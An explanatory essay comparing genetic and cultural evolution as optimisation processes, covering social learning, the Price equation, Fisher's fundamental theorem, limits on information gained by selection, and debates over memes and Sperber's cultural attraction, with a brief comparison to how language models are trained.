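# Cultural Transmission and Genetic Evolution as Optimisation Processes

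## Two ways of inheriting: genes and traditions

Cultural transmission is the passing of skills, beliefs and practices between individuals through imitation, teaching or other ways of learning from others. A tradition is a practice that persists in a group because people learn it from one another, such as a language, a recipe or a way of fixing a stone point to a spear. Humans therefore inherit both genes, from two parents at conception, and traditions, from many people over a lifetime. Most human abilities draw on both. A child's genes prepare it to acquire a language, but, as Borg, Buskell and colleagues point out in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), what the child hears around it determines whether it learns Farsi or Korean.

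Over many generations, both genes and traditions build up things that look designed. Natural selection produced birds' wings, and boatbuilders who copied and altered their elders' boats arrived at hulls that no builder could have worked out alone. In 1871 Charles Darwin wrote of a "curious parallel" between the way species change and the way languages do, as Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues recount in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (2024). The mathematics came only in 1973, when the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, provoked by public claims that genes fix intelligence, published the first models in which people could acquire traits from members of the group other than their parents.

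In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) finds that culture shows a pattern of descent with modification reminiscent of Darwinian evolution. More than one mechanism could produce this pattern, so the mechanisms must be examined before deciding whether genes and traditions go through the same kind of process or only produce similar results.

### How genes change a population

Genes are stretches of DNA that an organism's cells copy and pass on to its offspring, a process called inheritance. Occasional copying mistakes, or mutations, create different versions of a gene, called alleles. A population with several alleles of the same gene has (genetic) variation. The fitness of an allele's carriers is the average number of surviving offspring they leave.

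Aphids can reproduce without mating, in which case each daughter is a copy of her mother. Suppose 100 aphids in a population of 1,000 carry an allele for a waxier coat and leave 1.1 surviving daughters each on average, while the others leave one. In the next generation, 110 aphids out of 1,010 are waxy, or 10.9% instead of 10%. This small change compounds because the ratio of waxy to ordinary aphids grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. After fifty generations the ratio has risen from 1 to 9 to about 13 to 1, and 93% of the population is waxy. This is natural selection, the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how many offspring their carriers leave. The proportional advantage, here 0.1, is called the selection coefficient and written *s*. In general, a variant with share *p* has the share *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sp*) one generation later.

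Averages leave out accidents, however, such as a ladybird eating a waxy aphid before the aphid has any daughters. Random drift is the change in an allele's frequency that comes from such accidents, and it matters most when few individuals carry the allele. If the wax made no difference, the allele's share would still change randomly from generation to generation until the allele had either vanished or taken over. An allele that began in a single aphid out of 1,000 would have one chance in 1,000 of taking over. Even with the 10% advantage, a lone waxy aphid's line dies out about four times in five, on the usual assumptions about chance differences in family size. Drift may therefore spread an allele that isn't useful or eliminate a useful one.

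Darwin knew nothing of DNA. His reasoning required that parents differ in their ability to survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents in whatever makes the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) stresses that the cause of the resemblance does not matter, because offspring that learned a skill from their parents would resemble them too. Traditions can also drift, as genes do. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, a simulation study, copying between any two randomly chosen individuals is equivalent to random drift. A pot decoration could spread throughout a village this way even if no potter preferred it.

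### Learning from others

An animal that learns alone tries things out and observes what happens. This can take time and energy, and occasionally kill the animal, as Veit, Weißhaupt and colleagues note in *Emulative learning of a two-step task in free-ranging domestic pigs* (2023). Social learning, which is any learning that others influence, is a short cut because the animal can use what others have already found out, such as whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

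The short cut takes several forms, including imitation, in which the learner reproduces the model's actions, and emulation, in which the learner sees the result and finds its own way to it. A cook who tastes a sauce in a restaurant and works out a version at home is emulating. Human children sometimes imitate so closely that they copy steps that plainly contribute nothing, which chimpanzees do not do, according to *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens*. Chimpanzees learn from one another, but slowly. Young ones can need up to four years to become proficient at cracking palm nuts with a stone hammer and anvil, and *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* adds that the adults they watch rarely correct or encourage them.

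Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026), in *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, define teaching as modifying one's behaviour so that someone else can learn, which includes teasing, storytelling and assigning chores as well as giving lessons. They observed children in two Ethiopian communities and found that teaching was associated with "opaque" knowledge, such as marriage norms, where a learner cannot see how an action serves its purpose. Episodes that involved teaching were about 15 percentage points more likely than other episodes to concern such knowledge, and 8 points less likely to concern skills that were difficult but visible, such as making a bow.

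The line between learning alone and learning from others is not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a child who explores by herself is still among houses, tools and domestic animals that earlier people shaped. What she discovers therefore depends partly on those people.

### Where the two inheritances differ

A human child inherits genes from two parents but can learn traditions from any number of people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard names for the directions in which traditions pass. Transmission from parents to their children, the only route human genes take, is called vertical. Transmission from other members of the parents' generation is called oblique, and transmission between peers is called horizontal.

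How much each direction matters for traditions depends on the learner's age, and estimates also depend on how researchers ask. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, cite an observational study of the Aka, foragers of the Congo Basin, in which parents supplied 71.4% of the teaching that infants received. Later in childhood, other children do much of the teaching. *Where innovations flourish* reports that among observed Hadza and BaYaka foragers aged 3 to 18, about 75% of teaching in subsistence skills passed from child to child. Interviews gave different results. Of 50 adult Chabu men in Ethiopia who described how they had learned to hunt with a spear, 80% mentioned their father. When researchers asked 28 adolescent Chabu with whom they preferred to go spear hunting, only 14% mentioned their father, and 42% mentioned other adults. The two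 questions differ, and Hewlett and colleagues suspect that the older men's answers partly reflect ideas about who ought to teach a boy to hunt.

Custom also affects whom children learn from, though it can't change how many people they get their DNA from. Bira and colleagues analysed two-hour observations of 59 children. Among the Nyangatom, herders with a strict hierarchy of age groups, children learned more from parents and other adults. Among the more egalitarian Koygu, hunters who also farm, they learned more from other children, especially between the ages of 7 and 12. Two hours is a small sample of a childhood, and the difference may be due as much to large families and crowded villages as to egalitarian values.

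The direction of transmission affects which traits can spread. If children learned only from their parents, a tradition that reduced its followers' number of offspring would become rarer, just as a harmful allele does. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* infers that when people also learn from others, a trait can spread even though it lowers the fitness of those who bear it. Direction also affects how fast traditions change. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes traditions passed among peers as prone to rapid change and those passed from parent to offspring as potentially very stable. It gives the example of minnows, which learn from one another to recognise a predator in far less than a generation.

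Traditions, unlike genes, can also pass on what people learn during their lives. A potter who discovers a better glaze can teach it to others, but nothing she learns changes the DNA in her egg cells. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired changes Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, although Darwin believed in it too. He supposed that particles from every part of the body travelled to the sex cells and carried a lifetime's changes with them. Geneticists no longer accept the idea as an explanation of how DNA changes, but it is a fair description of how traditions are inherited.

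It also gives traditions a way to change without any selection. Suppose every household in a village boils a root for one hour, and each cook finds by trial that two hours gives a better meal. The next generation starts at two hours, whomever it copies. Selection played no part in this change, because the recipes were all the same to begin with. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, call this process guided variation, a term coined by the modellers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. They contrast it with selection, which can act only where variants already differ.

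The cooks were also trying to make a better meal, whereas mutation has no goal. A drought does not make mutations for drought resistance more likely. Mesoudi's *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) argues that new cultural variants do tend in particular directions, and that a theory of cultural evolution can accommodate this if it studies where the tendencies come from. It rejects both the view of many scholars that cultural evolution fails as an idea because people create new variants on purpose, and the view of some defenders that cultural variation is as blind as mutation. A population may also wait a long time for a helpful mutation, whereas *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation*, a modelling paper, assumes that people produce plenty of innovations with little or no wait. Foresight does not guarantee success, however. As the title of *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing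 Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* indicates, choosing whatever suits present conditions can do harm when conditions fluctuate.

Cultural traits may blend in a way that genes do not. A tall parent and a short one may have a child of medium height, because many genes affect height, but the alleles stay distinct, and either extreme can return among the grandchildren. A cook who has watched five people salt a stew, however, can use the average amount. If every learner averages what *n* people picked at random do, the variance of the practice (the usual measure of its spread) falls to 1/*n* of its former value in each round of learning. If each learner copies five people, the variance is below 1% of its original value after three rounds. Averaging would soon erase a rare improvement unless new variants kept arriving or learners strongly favoured the better ones. According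 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the less faithful the copying, the stronger selection must be for improvements to survive.

These contrasts are sharpest for animals like ourselves. Bacteria, by contrast, pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and *African harps as units of cultural evolution*, a study of instrument design, notes that some biological units have transmission routes as varied as those of cultural ones. *The Double Pedigree* lists other channels of inheritance besides genes and traditions, including chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering their sequence, and surroundings that ancestors have modified, as beavers do by building dams.

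### Three questions about culture

Writers on the subject often run together three questions that need separate answers.

One dispute is whether culture evolves. Everyone agrees that it changes, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) holds that a change in the distribution of cultural traits is not enough, and that whether it counts as evolution depends on the mechanisms behind it. Borg and colleagues think the mechanisms qualify, because evolution occurs in any material that has variation, reproduction and selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin object that culture has no true counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that forcing it into this scheme leaves out the power relations and local histories that explain why societies change. Part of the dispute is over how closely culture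 has to resemble genes. Richard Dawkins's theory of "memes", units of culture that people copy from one another much as cells copy genes, requires the closest resemblance.

Evidence that culture evolves is not evidence that it optimises. An optimiser is a process that reliably moves a system towards states that rank high on some measure, and it need not have intentions. The pot decoration that spread by random copying changed the village's pottery without improving it on any measure. In the case of the boiled root, by contrast, meals improved although no recipe outcompeted another. Anyone who claims that culture optimises has to name the measure.

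Finally, culture alters selection on genes only if a tradition changes which people leave more offspring, and does so for enough generations that allele frequencies respond. The standard example is dairying, which gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk sugar. A practice could redirect genetic selection even if it was harmful or stayed exactly the same for five thousand years.

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) draw conclusions about the training of AI models from human evolution, so the comparison needs training as a third process. A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, so the output is random too. A training program feeds the network passages of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, and computes an error, which is larger when the network gave the correct fragment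 a lower probability. The program then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and moves each one a small step that way. This is called gradient descent, and the program repeats it over vast quantities of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, human judges or automatic tests score the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In both stages engineers choose the measure, either the error or the score, before training starts, whereas no one chose a measure for the aphids or the village cooks.

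## What makes a process an optimiser

Whether a process counts as an optimiser depends on how reliably it moves a system towards high-ranking states. Under the test in *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), the system must move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keep doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley passes because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts and however often someone nudges it. Billiard balls fail because moving one mid-shot changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap also fails, because it keeps water in the bottle but does nothing to return water that has already escaped.

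*Defining optimization*, an undated research note, says that there is no generally accepted formal definition of optimisation. It counts very simple systems like a rolling ball as genuine but uninteresting optimisers, though many people would hesitate to call the ball one. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A wall across the slope would stop the ball, whereas a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the wall.

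Gradient descent also counts as an optimiser. Flint's example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess *x* and repeatedly moving it a small step in whichever direction reduces (*x*² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, it still returns to 1.414. The essay allows any number as the first guess, but not every number leads to 1.414. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, where the error is also zero, and with the step size in Flint's code, a guess of 100 makes the program overshoot further with each step. An optimiser can therefore have several end points, and from some starting points it may not reach any of them.

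Random drift is a harder case. Without new mutations, it always ends with one allele in the whole population, so it reliably produces uniformity. But chance determines which allele takes over, and if a storm killed half the carriers of the most common allele, drift would have no tendency to restore that allele's frequency. Drift therefore optimises uniformity, but nothing that anyone would call design. The example also shows why one has to name the measure before looking at the result. Otherwise, as *Defining optimization* points out, one could treat whatever a system ended up doing as its target.

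Fashions can cycle. Suppose a few people wear whatever hem length is uncommon and everyone else copies them. Hems rise until short skirts are common, and then they fall again. The leaders succeed in looking different, but skirts do not improve on any measure. If the cycle resumed after a cloth shortage, Flint's definition would count it as an optimiser whose target is the whole cycle. Flint compares such cycles to a satellite in orbit, but elsewhere in the same essay says that a satellite is not an optimiser, because a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. A cycle like this does not support the claim that culture builds useful things.

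Natural selection passes the test while conditions stay the same. Because the waxy coat gives a 10% advantage, the aphid population in the earlier example moves towards being all waxy whatever the starting mixture, provided there are enough waxy aphids that they are unlikely to die out by chance. If a ladybird ate half of the waxy aphids, their ratio to the others would recover in a little over seven generations. If it ate all of them, recovery would require a new mutation.

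### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out what natural selection requires. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and the variants must differ in how many offspring they leave. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example that lacks inheritance. Some stars burn longer than others, so long-lived stars are more likely to be visible on a given night. But stars do not pass on their traits to later stars, so they never accumulate features that make them burn longer.

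George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found an equation for how much a population changes. Its derivation needs only averages, as Gardner (2020) shows in *Price's equation made clear*. Each parent has a trait value *z*, which could be its height, or 1 for having some trait and 0 for lacking it. It leaves *w* offspring, whose average trait value is *z* + Δ*z*, where Δ*z* is whatever changed in transmission. Let E stand for the average over all parents, *w̄* for mean fitness and *z̄* for the mean trait. A parent with three offspring counts three times in the next generation, so the new mean is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) divided by *w̄*. Multiplying by *w̄* and subtracting *w̄z̄* gives the change:

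*w̄*Δ*z̄* = [E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*] + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The part in square brackets is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Hence:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Mean fitness times the change in the mean trait equals a selection term plus a transmission term. The selection term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which Gardner notes is also the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. Selection therefore doesn't change the mean trait if everyone has the same trait value or if the slope is zero.

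Suppose half the members of a population carry a trait and leave 1.1 offspring each, while the other half leave 1.0. Mean fitness is 1.05. E(*wz*) is 0.55 and *w̄z̄* is 0.525, so the covariance is 0.025. Dividing this by mean fitness shows that selection alone would raise the trait's share by 0.024. Now suppose that 5% of the carriers' offspring fail to inherit the trait and nobody else acquires it. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.05), or −0.0275. This slightly outweighs the covariance, so the trait's share falls by 0.002 even though carriers have 10% more offspring.

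The share stops falling at 45%, because carriers compete with more non-carriers as the trait becomes rarer, which increases their relative advantage. But if more than about 9.1% of carriers' offspring lost the trait, each carrier would leave fewer than one carrier on average, and the trait would disappear. Copying errors can therefore cancel the effect of selection. This is seldom a problem for DNA, because cells miscopy only about one base in a hundred million per generation, but it is much less clear how faithfully people copy ideas.

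The Price equation follows from definitions, so it cannot be false, and some critics consider it empty for that reason. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer who explains that his team will win by scoring more goals. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts that the equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. Prediction also requires the fitnesses and copying errors for each generation. Gardner defends the equation on the grounds that it defines selection and separates it from everything else, including luck if *w* is the expected rather than the actual number of offspring. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the definition outside biology, to songs, with the people who influenced a singer in place of parents.

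### How quickly a variant spreads

For a trait that individuals either have or lack, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that has it. If carriers have an advantage *s*, the selection term is *sp*(1 − *p*), and when *s* is small the change in one generation is

Δ*p* ≈ *sp*(1 − *p*)

With *s* = 0.1, a variant gains about 0.1 percentage points per generation when 1% of the population has it, and more than 2 points when half does. Its spread slows again as it nears 100%, because few individuals without it are left to replace.

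The changing speed makes spread awkward to calculate, but the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), behave more simply. As with the aphids, they grow by a factor of 1 + *s* every generation, so their natural logarithm rises by a constant amount:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] increases by ln(1 + *s*) ≈ *s* per generation

For a variant to go from 1% to 99%, its log-odds must rise from −4.6 to 4.6. This takes about 96 generations with a 10% advantage and over 900 with a 1% advantage. The formula can also be used to estimate the advantage from observed frequencies. If a variant went from 20% to 50% in 100 generations, its log-odds rose by 1.39, which implies an advantage of about 1.4% if the advantage was constant and neither drift nor migration contributed much.

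The same arithmetic appears in Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. The old confidence is multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence and divided by the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, just as a variant's old share is multiplied by its fitness and divided by mean fitness. The share of waxy aphids therefore rises from 10% by exactly as much as the probability of a 10% hypothesis rises after evidence that it made 1.1 times as likely as its rivals did. *Cells as the first data scientists* accordingly describes replicating populations as performing Bayesian inference, and *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) credits Harper with treating natural selection as a learning process.

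The match with Bayes' rule covers only the selection term, however, because the rule has no counterpart to mutation, faulty inheritance or drift. A variant's fitness often depends on how common it is, whereas evidence does not weaken as more people believe the hypothesis. Selection also provides information only about which of the population's existing variants reproduces best.

### What selection does and does not maximise

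In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Because variance is never negative, the theorem seems to imply that populations can only become fitter. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, the theorem came to typify the view of selection as an optimising force.

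We can check this with the Price equation, which becomes *w̄*Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*) + E(*w*Δ*w*) when the trait is fitness itself. The variance term can never lower mean fitness. In the aphid example the second term is zero, because each daughter has exactly her mother's fitness, so mean fitness rises from 1.01 to 1.0109 in one generation. In other populations the second term can be negative and large enough to outweigh the first, and mean fitness then falls.

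Selection can easily lower a population's average fitness when each individual's fitness depends on what others do. Suppose some aphids push their neighbours off the best leaves and damage the leaves. A pushy aphid always leaves 0.1 more daughters than a placid one, but each additional pushy aphid reduces the number of daughters that every aphid leaves. If none is pushy, each leaves 1.1 daughters, and if all are, each leaves 0.9. Because selection responds to relative fitness, it favours the pushy aphids at every stage, and the growing population becomes a shrinking one. Conversely, Yudkowsky points out that a gene whose bearer saved the entire species from extinction would not spread as a result, because those without the gene would benefit equally.

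Fisher probably did not mean the theorem to be about mean fitness. Sewall Wright pictured populations climbing hills of mean fitness and cited the theorem in support, but *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) quotes Fisher's protest that he had never written about that quantity. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* reads the theorem as describing only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from shifting gene frequencies, with the average effect of each gene held constant. Those effects usually depend on the frequencies, so mean fitness can rise or fall overall. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* concludes that variance in fitness guarantees change but may not bring progress.

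*The purpose of adaptation* defends the more ambitious interpretation that the theorem explains why organisms look as if their purpose were to maximise their own fitness, even though they do so imperfectly. The aphids' decline is compatible with this, because each aphid does better by being pushy than placid, whatever the others do, even though pushiness harms the population.

Even when selection raises fitness, it may stop far short of the best possible result. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) illustrates this with the *NK* model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the 1980s. A population begins with one random DNA sequence, and beneficial mutations spread through the whole population one after another. Evolution stops at a local peak, a sequence from which any single change would reduce fitness. If every site in the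 DNA affects fitness independently, the only peak is the best possible sequence, and the population reaches it after changing about three-quarters of its sites. If every site alters the effect of every other, a population with a genome of five million sites stops evolving after about 17 beneficial mutations, which change only about one site in 300,000.

Real genomes lie between these extremes, since interactions between genes are ubiquitous but no gene interacts with everything. The extreme in which every gene interacts with all the others still shows that a process can move uphill at every step and improve very little. Gradient descent is also a local method, and Flint's program settled on −1.414 because of where it started. But the program's measure is fixed, whereas in evolution the spread of a new variant can change what is fit.

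### How much selection can build

Biologists have also tried to calculate, in bits, how much design selection can accumulate. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so a process that eliminates half the possibilities supplies one bit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) recount in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that Motoo Kimura's 1961 work and a later paper by R. P. Worden suggested that the information a population can gain is limited by its differences in fitness, the extent to which some individuals leave more offspring than others.

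Yudkowsky tried to quantify the limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection can pick one in eight, which amounts to 3 bits of information. For mammals, he estimated roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes of the whole population. He then assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. With one copying error per hundred million bases, he inferred that selection could protect only about a hundred million bases from decay, so the meaningful part of the human genome had to fit into 25 megabytes.

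His own simulation did not support this, and he added a note asking readers not to cite the calculation. According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, the error was in the step from deaths to mutations. Individuals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so one death can remove several. If individuals carry *N* harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by roughly √*N*, and removing the worse half lowers the average by about that much. The amount of DNA that selection can protect is then proportional to one over the square of the mutation rate. For mammals that would be around 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times more than the human genome contains. This assumes that selection always removes the worst individuals, which it does not, so neither this figure nor the earlier 25 megabytes is an estimate for real genomes.

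Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They define information as how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what chance and mutation alone would produce. The most information a population can gain per generation is its size times the cost of selection, or twice that if it reproduces sexually and selection acts on both parents. This limit is higher than the early ones by a factor of the population size, but a population can approach it only when selection on each gene is weak. If only the carriers of a new allele could breed, the allele would take over in one generation, and the population would gain one bit for each bit of cost. Much of the cost of strong selection comes from making an allele spread faster, which doesn't change the final result. Weak selection shifts the odds only slightly for each allele, but it can act on thousands of alleles at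 once.

In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites, each with a good and a bad allele. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits per site, so the alleles at any one site were close to random. Across all the sites this added up to 88 bits, and the population had far more good alleles than expected by chance. For a hypothetical human population of 10,000, they calculate that selection could accumulate enough information to specify a tenth of the genome in about a million generations, or some 600 bits per generation, compared with Yudkowsky's figure of one bit. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains.

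We can't work out how much selection has built by counting the DNA sites it now protects. In Peck and Waxman's extreme case, selection protects all five million sites, which hold ten million bits by a simple count, but it changed only 17 of those sites.

Yudkowsky's other post from 2007 applies this kind of accounting to corporations. He argues that people design a company's complicated features, and that bankruptcy contributes only a few bits by removing the worst designs. Corporations compete, fail and occasionally produce spin-offs, but he says complex adaptations also need faithful inheritance and a lasting link between traits and reproduction, over many rounds in which newcomers replace much of the population. He argues that a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection cannot accumulate over more than about four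 generations, and corporations have had at most ten.

One commenter on the post objected that selection can matter without building anything complex. For example, if a single self-copying machine lost its off switch, its descendants could overrun the rest in one step. Another objected that companies copy successful ideas from one another without anything like biological reproduction. This second objection exposes a gap in the argument, which treats the company as the thing that reproduces. A bookkeeping method can spread to hundreds of firms while its first user is still in business, and how well it fares under selection depends on how accurately each firm copies it.

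## Memes: are ideas replicators like genes?

Richard Dawkins would use the word "meme" for a bookkeeping method that spreads from firm to firm. Dawkins (1976) introduced the word in *Memes*, the closing chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, giving tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots as examples. He counts both genes and memes as replicators. A replicator is anything whose copies share its peculiarities, so that a change in one copy reappears in the copies of that copy.

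Dawkins starts from the observation, which few people would dispute, that people copy ideas from one another by listening, reading and watching, and that the copies vary. Some ideas also spread further than others, because brains have limited time and memory. He infers that ideas will come to have whatever features help them spread, even if those features don't benefit the people who hold them. For example, a gene for celibacy would soon die out because its carriers would leave no children. But the idea of celibacy could spread among priests if being unmarried gave them more time to influence boys who have not yet chosen a career.

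A chain letter fits the argument closely. Suppose readers of a letter are asked to send out five copies, and 15% do so. Each letter leads to 0.75 new ones on average, so 1,000 letters dwindle to about 56 after ten rounds. If someone adds a warning that a man who broke the chain lost his job, and 25% of readers now comply, each letter leads to 1.25 new ones on average, and 1,000 letters become about 9,300 over the same ten rounds. The readers gain nothing and lose time and postage. Dawkins thinks the threat of hell fire helps religions persist in a similar way, through its psychological impact.

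This argument doesn't depend on DNA. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point in 1995 by describing natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure that works whatever it runs on, just as long division gives the same answer in pencil or in chalk. This shows only that culture could evolve by selection. Dawkins wrote in notes to the 1989 edition that he was not sure whether human culture met the conditions. He had aimed to show that DNA is not the only possible basis for evolution.

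In *The Meme Machine* (1999), the psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that memes drove the growth of the human brain. In her account, once some of our ancestors could imitate, the best imitators picked up the most useful skills and left more children. Others then benefited from copying the best imitators and mating with them. Since imitation is hard and takes a large brain, brains grew, and they became better at copying whatever ideas were spreading. According to *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020), she thought that memes at first helped their carriers to reproduce and later spread whether or not they gave this help. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, Blackmore describes language, music and technology as parasites that evolved for their own sake and often became symbiotic.

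The early steps of her account are hard to distinguish from the more ordinary idea that useful skills gave an advantage to people who could learn them. Her distinctive claim is that brains also adapted to ideas that spread without being useful. Fossil skulls show how large brains were, but not which ideas people copied, so the increase in brain size alone is weak evidence for this claim.

### What counts as one meme

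Dawkins defines a meme loosely, as any piece of culture distinctive enough for people to copy on its own. If a radio station uses a single phrase of Beethoven's Ninth as its call sign, that phrase is a meme. Similarly, if some people believe A without B and others believe B without A, then A and B are separate memes, but if nearly everyone who believes one also believes the other, it is convenient to treat them as one. He had defined genes just as loosely, as stretches of chromosome that cells copy accurately enough for selection to act on them.

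The analogy with genes works well for the spelling of a word. "Jail" and "gaol" compete for the same place in a sentence, much as two alleles compete for the same place on a chromosome, although Dawkins thought memes had no equivalent of alleles. Other knowledge is harder to divide into separate units. *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, a book review in Times Higher Education, reports the anthropologist Maurice Bloch's argument that any count of the "bits" in a farmer's knowledge of the weather would be arbitrary.

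Religions raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the anthropologist Adam Kuper's objection that an idea about God cannot be separated from the related ideas in a particular religion, such as those about forgiveness and retribution. Memeticists can reply that a gene's effect also depends on the other genes around it. This is a fair answer to the charge that connected ideas cannot evolve, but it does not show where one meme ends and the next begins. A single missionary converts some people, but others come to believe after years among believers, so it is also often impossible to say whose belief a convert copied. Researchers can still count the believers, but they should not expect to find anything like Mendel's laws, which describe how parents pass on discrete genes.

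Selection does not need discrete units, however, because the Price equation only requires that each individual have a measurable trait, such as how much salt a cook puts in a stew. If people more often copy the cooks who use more salt, stews become saltier, and measuring that change does not require counting the memes in a recipe. The difficulty of defining units therefore weakens the close comparison with genes much more than it weakens the case for selection in culture.

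### Copying or rebuilding

Dawkins admits that he is "on shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied. He took many ideas from the biologist Robert Trivers, and says he changed their emphasis and blended them with his own. His defence is that a meme is only the essential part of an idea that everyone who understands it shares. Differences between people's versions of Darwin's theory are then not part of the meme.

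Copying can look accurate if we leave out whatever people get wrong. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution: A review of theoretical challenges*, repeat an example from the philosophers Lewens and Buskell, in which Andrew sings a line from a song and Tim tries to copy him. Tim might get the melody right but sing in a different key, or change some of the words. Whether he has copied Andrew accurately depends on which of these features we count. Geneticists can settle such questions by comparing DNA sequences, but researchers who study culture have no equivalent standard.

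The anthropologist Dan Sperber made a more fundamental objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). One thing can cause another that resembles it without being copied. One person's laugh can set a room laughing, but nobody learns how to laugh from it. For real copying, the information that makes the second thing like the first must come from the first. Sperber thinks this seldom happens in culture. People usually take a few hints from what they see or hear and rebuild the rest from what they already know. Because human minds have much in common, people tend to rebuild an idea in similar ways, pulling it towards certain forms that Sperber calls attractors.

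In Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), Sperber illustrates selection and attraction with *Little Red Riding Hood*. Someone who had only heard a version that ends when the wolf eats the girl might not bother to retell it (selection), or might retell it with a happy ending of her own (attraction). He argues that the story has stayed stable because people's changes tend to cancel one another out, so no one has to copy it faithfully.

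Suppose that everyone who hears the story tells it to the same number of people. One in ten of those who heard the happy ending leaves it out, and half of those who heard the story without one add one. Even if no version has a happy ending at first, half of them do after one round of telling and 70% after two, and the share settles at 83%. No version reaches more listeners than any other, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for all of the change.

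Suppose instead that nobody repairs the story, but people who heard the happy ending retell the story to twice as many listeners as people who didn't. If one in ten of those who heard the happy ending still leaves it out, the share of versions that end happily settles at 80%, provided that some versions had the happy ending to begin with. A folklorist who found that about four-fifths of versions ended happily could not tell from this alone which process was responsible. She could find out by giving people the version without the happy ending and watching whether they added one or retold the story less.

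Attraction can therefore keep a tradition stable without accurate copying, and it passes Flint's test for an optimiser because the happy ending comes back however many people forget it. But it moves the story towards a form that people's minds already favour, and if their minds stay the same, the story stops changing once it reaches that form. Further improvement requires new variants for selection to act on, or people whose idea of a good story changes with the stories they hear.

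It is less clear how much of culture works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Sperber's view with a person who eats a slice of Victoria sponge and then bakes one. She already knew the recipe, and the cake merely reminded her of it. This explains why she baked a sponge that day, but not how she learned the recipe. If she learned it from a cookbook, she copied the quantities and the order of the steps, so the attractor in her mind is itself a product of copying. The same may be true of many attractors that people are not born with.

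The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd accept that people rebuild ideas but deny that this rules out selection. If a town's bakers all know how to make a sponge, a ginger cake and banana bread, selection can still occur among the three, depending on whom people imitate and which cakes they like. Henrich and Boyd also argue that improvements can accumulate even when individuals copy inaccurately. Suppose everyone in a village ties nets with the same knot, and a learner who watches one of them has a 20% chance of mistaking it for another kind. If the learner watches five people and adopts the knot he thinks he saw most often, his chance of error falls to about 6%. Copying the majority would preserve the knot much more reliably than copying one person, but it would also make it hard for a better knot to spread.

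Spelling shows that rebuilding can even make copying more accurate. Someone copying a badly written "a" recognises the letter and writes her own, so small errors disappear instead of building up. But people also change spellings to match how words sound. Many write "definately" without having seen anyone else do it, so counting the misspellings cannot show who copied the mistake and who reinvented it.

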